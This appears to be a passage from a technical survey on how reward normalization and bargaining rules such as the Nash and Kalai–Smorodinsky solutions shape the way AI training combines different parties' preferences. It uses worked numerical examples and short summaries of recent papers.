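In the coffee study, training one mix for everyone raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than they were under the untrained mix. If the untrained mix were the disagreement point, those groups would have no reason to agree to the trained one.

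The improvement from separate mixes extends to a bargain in which the parties can divide resources and each use their own share, but not to shared outcomes, such as whether the Earth's forests survive. The study also treats people's rescaled ratings as utilities, so it assumes a common scale.

### Rescaling rewards before combining them

A single model for all users needs a rule for combining their rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) treats the average reward across user types as a natural choice, but that average depends on the unit of each type's reward.

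*MPO* (2025) describes two common ways to normalize rewards, one of which is to subtract each reward's lowest value. This matters most for max-min training, which maximizes the lowest reward, because a reward that is lower than the others on every response would otherwise largely determine the outcome. Subtracting the minimum fixes the zero point but not the unit. In the two-party example, both minima are already 0, so max-min training would still be as sensitive to rescaling as equal gains.

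Another way is variance normalization, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, both calculated from whatever collection of responses the developers use. *ParetoHqD* (2025) takes a third approach, similar to range normalization, and describes a compromise by how far each reward has moved from its minimum toward its maximum.

The first experiments with variance normalization in trained agents drew on moral philosophy. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, with one to ten people on the tracks. They compared two ways of combining moral theories, Nash voting and variance voting. In Nash voting, each theory is represented by a player that learns to cast a limited budget of votes for the actions the theory favors. In variance voting, the agent adds up the theories' variance-normalized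 evaluations of each action, weighted by its credence in each theory.

The number of people on the tracks affected which theory prevailed under variance voting but not under Nash voting. This is expected in theory when designers normalize once over many situations. But the researchers wrote the reward functions themselves and trained each variant only once. The experiment shows that agents can learn to follow either rule, but not which distribution a one-time bargain should use.

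*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) transforms each reward before adding them up, so that improvements count for less once a reward is satisfactory. Designers can reasonably decide what counts as satisfactory when the rewards represent qualities such as helpfulness. But if each reward represented a party, that decision would replace the party's own attitude to risk with the designers', much as imposing a bounded utility function would.

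### Scaling for stable training

According to *MPO*, most work that combines several objectives normalizes rewards to stabilize training. If one reward runs from 0 to 1,000 and another from 0 to 1, the first dominates every update. A scale chosen to prevent this, rather than for fairness, may be a poor measure of what each party has at stake.

Some training methods also use the Nash solution. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses it to assign credit for a response's reward, to help keep training stable. In *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), the bargainers are the loss functions of a single model. They first compete until none can lower its loss alone, and the optimizer then maximizes the product of the improvements from that point.

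Evidence that such methods converge doesn't help determine whether people's utilities have a common scale. The second method shows how a system could compute a disagreement point instead of having someone stipulate it. Among real parties, though, a point derived from competition would favor whoever does best in a conflict. Garrido-Merchán notes that designers must specify each agent's fallback but usually leave it implicit.

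### Training for the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to predictors that serve several groups. The disagreement point is each group's error under a baseline predictor, and the ideal point is its error under a predictor trained for that group alone. Suppose the baseline error is 30% for two groups, and the best possible error is 10% for the first and 25% for the second. A predictor with errors of 20% and 27.5% then gives each group half of its possible improvement.

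Developers can find these ideal points by training one extra predictor per group. A bargain over the accessible universe offers no such measurement.

Nash-like outcomes can also appear without anyone aiming for them. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies generative models retrained on outputs selected according to mixed preferences. If a fraction q of the preference weight favors one kind of output and the rest favors a very different kind, the first kind's share, a, settles at q, which maximizes the weighted Nash product a^q × (1 − a)^(1−q). In simulations, the share matched this prediction almost exactly when the two kinds were far apart and less well when they were close together. Each kind's share is proportional to its preference weight, as in the credence-weighted lottery between two moral theories, and does not depend on how intense the preferences are.

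Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, built a model that proposes divisions of utility and steered it towards the Nash solution. On their measure of efficiency, where an exact solver would score 100%, the model scored 99.45% on synthetic problems, 88.67% on one set of human negotiations and 54.24% on another. It never left a party below its disagreement utility. The model takes the utilities and disagreement points as given, so the experiments test whether a system can find the Nash outcome, not whether that outcome is fair.

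*Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Xu and Luo, 2026) uses the Nash product to score search algorithms. Averaging the parties' results can give a good score to solutions that serve one party well and the other badly, and the Nash product corrects for this.

The Nash solution doesn't depend on the units of each party's utility, but this property can fail when a designer builds the solution into a larger objective. Levine and colleagues propose that an AI system choose between decision methods, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, by maximizing the expected Nash product minus the method's cost. In the two-party example, a rule that splits resources evenly yields a product of 0.354, and a full calculation yields 0.385. If the calculation costs 0.1 more than the rule, the system should split evenly. If the designer instead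 writes B's utility as 10√y, the gain from calculating rises from 0.031 to 0.31, and the system should calculate.

Taking an expectation causes a similar problem. Suppose the system thinks B's utility is equally likely to be y or √y. The expected product is largest when B gets 41%. Writing the second possibility as 10√y lowers B's share to 35%. A system that is unsure what a party wants therefore needs a common scale for its different guesses, even under the Nash solution.

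### Bargaining from directions alone

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) avoids utility numbers. A mediator starts from a proposed outcome, described as a point in a space of options, and asks each party which direction it would most like to move in. Instead of naming a direction, the parties can say whether they prefer a nearby proposal, and the mediator can estimate the direction from enough answers.

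Adding up the directions with equal weight doesn't work. If one party wants to move left along a line and the other wants to move right, the two cancel and the mediator stays wherever it started. The method therefore multiplies each party's direction by the distance from the current proposal to that party's favorite outcome. With x for the current proposal, x*ᵢ for party i's favorite and dᵢ for its preferred direction (an arrow of length 1), each step is

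new x = x + step size × the sum over all parties of |x − x*ᵢ| × dᵢ.

A party's utility function affects only the direction. Multiplying the function by ten, or applying any increasing function to it, changes neither the party's ranking of outcomes nor the direction of fastest improvement.

Multiplying a party's utility by a positive constant doesn't change the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, but other increasing transformations can change them. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, one party's cost is x², the other's is (x − 1)², and each has a cost of 1 without agreement. All three methods choose 0.5. If the first party's cost becomes x⁴, the directions that reduce each party's cost stay the same, but the Nash solution moves to 0.596 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 0.618. Gupta and colleagues use cases like this to prove that no method based only on directions can always find either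 solution.

They regard such transformations as exaggeration or as errors in modeling preferences. But under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a party with cost x⁴ has different preferences over gambles from one with cost x². The method is unaffected by the change because it ignores attitudes to risk.

In one experiment, ten simulated agents in two groups of five chose positions on a plane. Each group's goal was to stay close together and away from the other group. Squaring one group's costs skewed the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes in that group's favor but left the direction-based outcome balanced. In another experiment, a mediator divided a fund among up to 50 stocks for ten investors, across 100 scenarios. Outcomes based on yes-or-no comparisons came closer to those based on exact directions as the number of comparisons grew.

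The method still needs a scale, which comes from how distance between options is measured. On a line, it selects the average of the parties' favorite points. In the two-party example, A and B each get half. If the mediator describes a division by the square of A's share instead of the share itself, the midpoint gives A 71%. If the parties are dividing 10²² stars and the mediator uses the logarithm of A's holding, starting from one star, the midpoint gives A 10¹¹ stars and B the rest, which is nearly all of them. Investors who divide a fund have an obvious way to measure distance, but parties that disagree about the long-term future may not.

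Parties can also still exaggerate their preferences. If one party's favorite point is 0 and the other's is 0.7, the result is 0.35, but the second party can move it to 0.5 by claiming that its favorite is 1. Because the steps don't use a disagreement point, they don't ensure that every party gains.

### Agents trained on different fairness rules

Different developers might build AI systems that follow different bargaining rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* tested what happens when such systems meet. In one game, two agents repeatedly choose between options B and S, and both get nothing in any round where their choices differ. B gives the larger total payoff, while S gives the worse-off agent more. For example, the payoffs could be (4, 1) for B and (2, 2) for S.

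Agents that had trained together cooperated. Agents that had trained separately did slightly worse if they followed the same rule, and much worse if one maximized the total payoff and the other disliked inequality. The results followed the same pattern in a more complex game in which the agents collected coins. In games with only one sensible way to cooperate, separately trained agents usually cooperated.

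The agents knew each other's payoffs and measured them in the same units. Without that, agents could fail even if they agreed on the rule. If the second agent's payoffs are multiplied by four, the options become B (4, 4) and S (2, 8). Maximizing the total payoff now selects S, and maximizing the worse-off agent's payoff selects B, the reverse of their original choices. The Nash solution, a coin flip between B and S, stays the same.

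Stastny and colleagues also trained agents that accept several rules and try another when they notice that their counterpart follows a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when they had no rule in common. However, an agent willing to follow either of two rules ends up following the only one that a stubborn counterpart accepts, so developers have a reason to make their agents stubborn.

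*Projection Optimization* (2025) has since approached such disagreements by training one model for several groups. Each group weighs the same objectives by its own rule, and so has its own set of acceptable results. The training algorithm searches for the result closest to the region that all groups accept. The distance depends on the units of the rewards, so designers have to fix a scale before they can say which result is closest.
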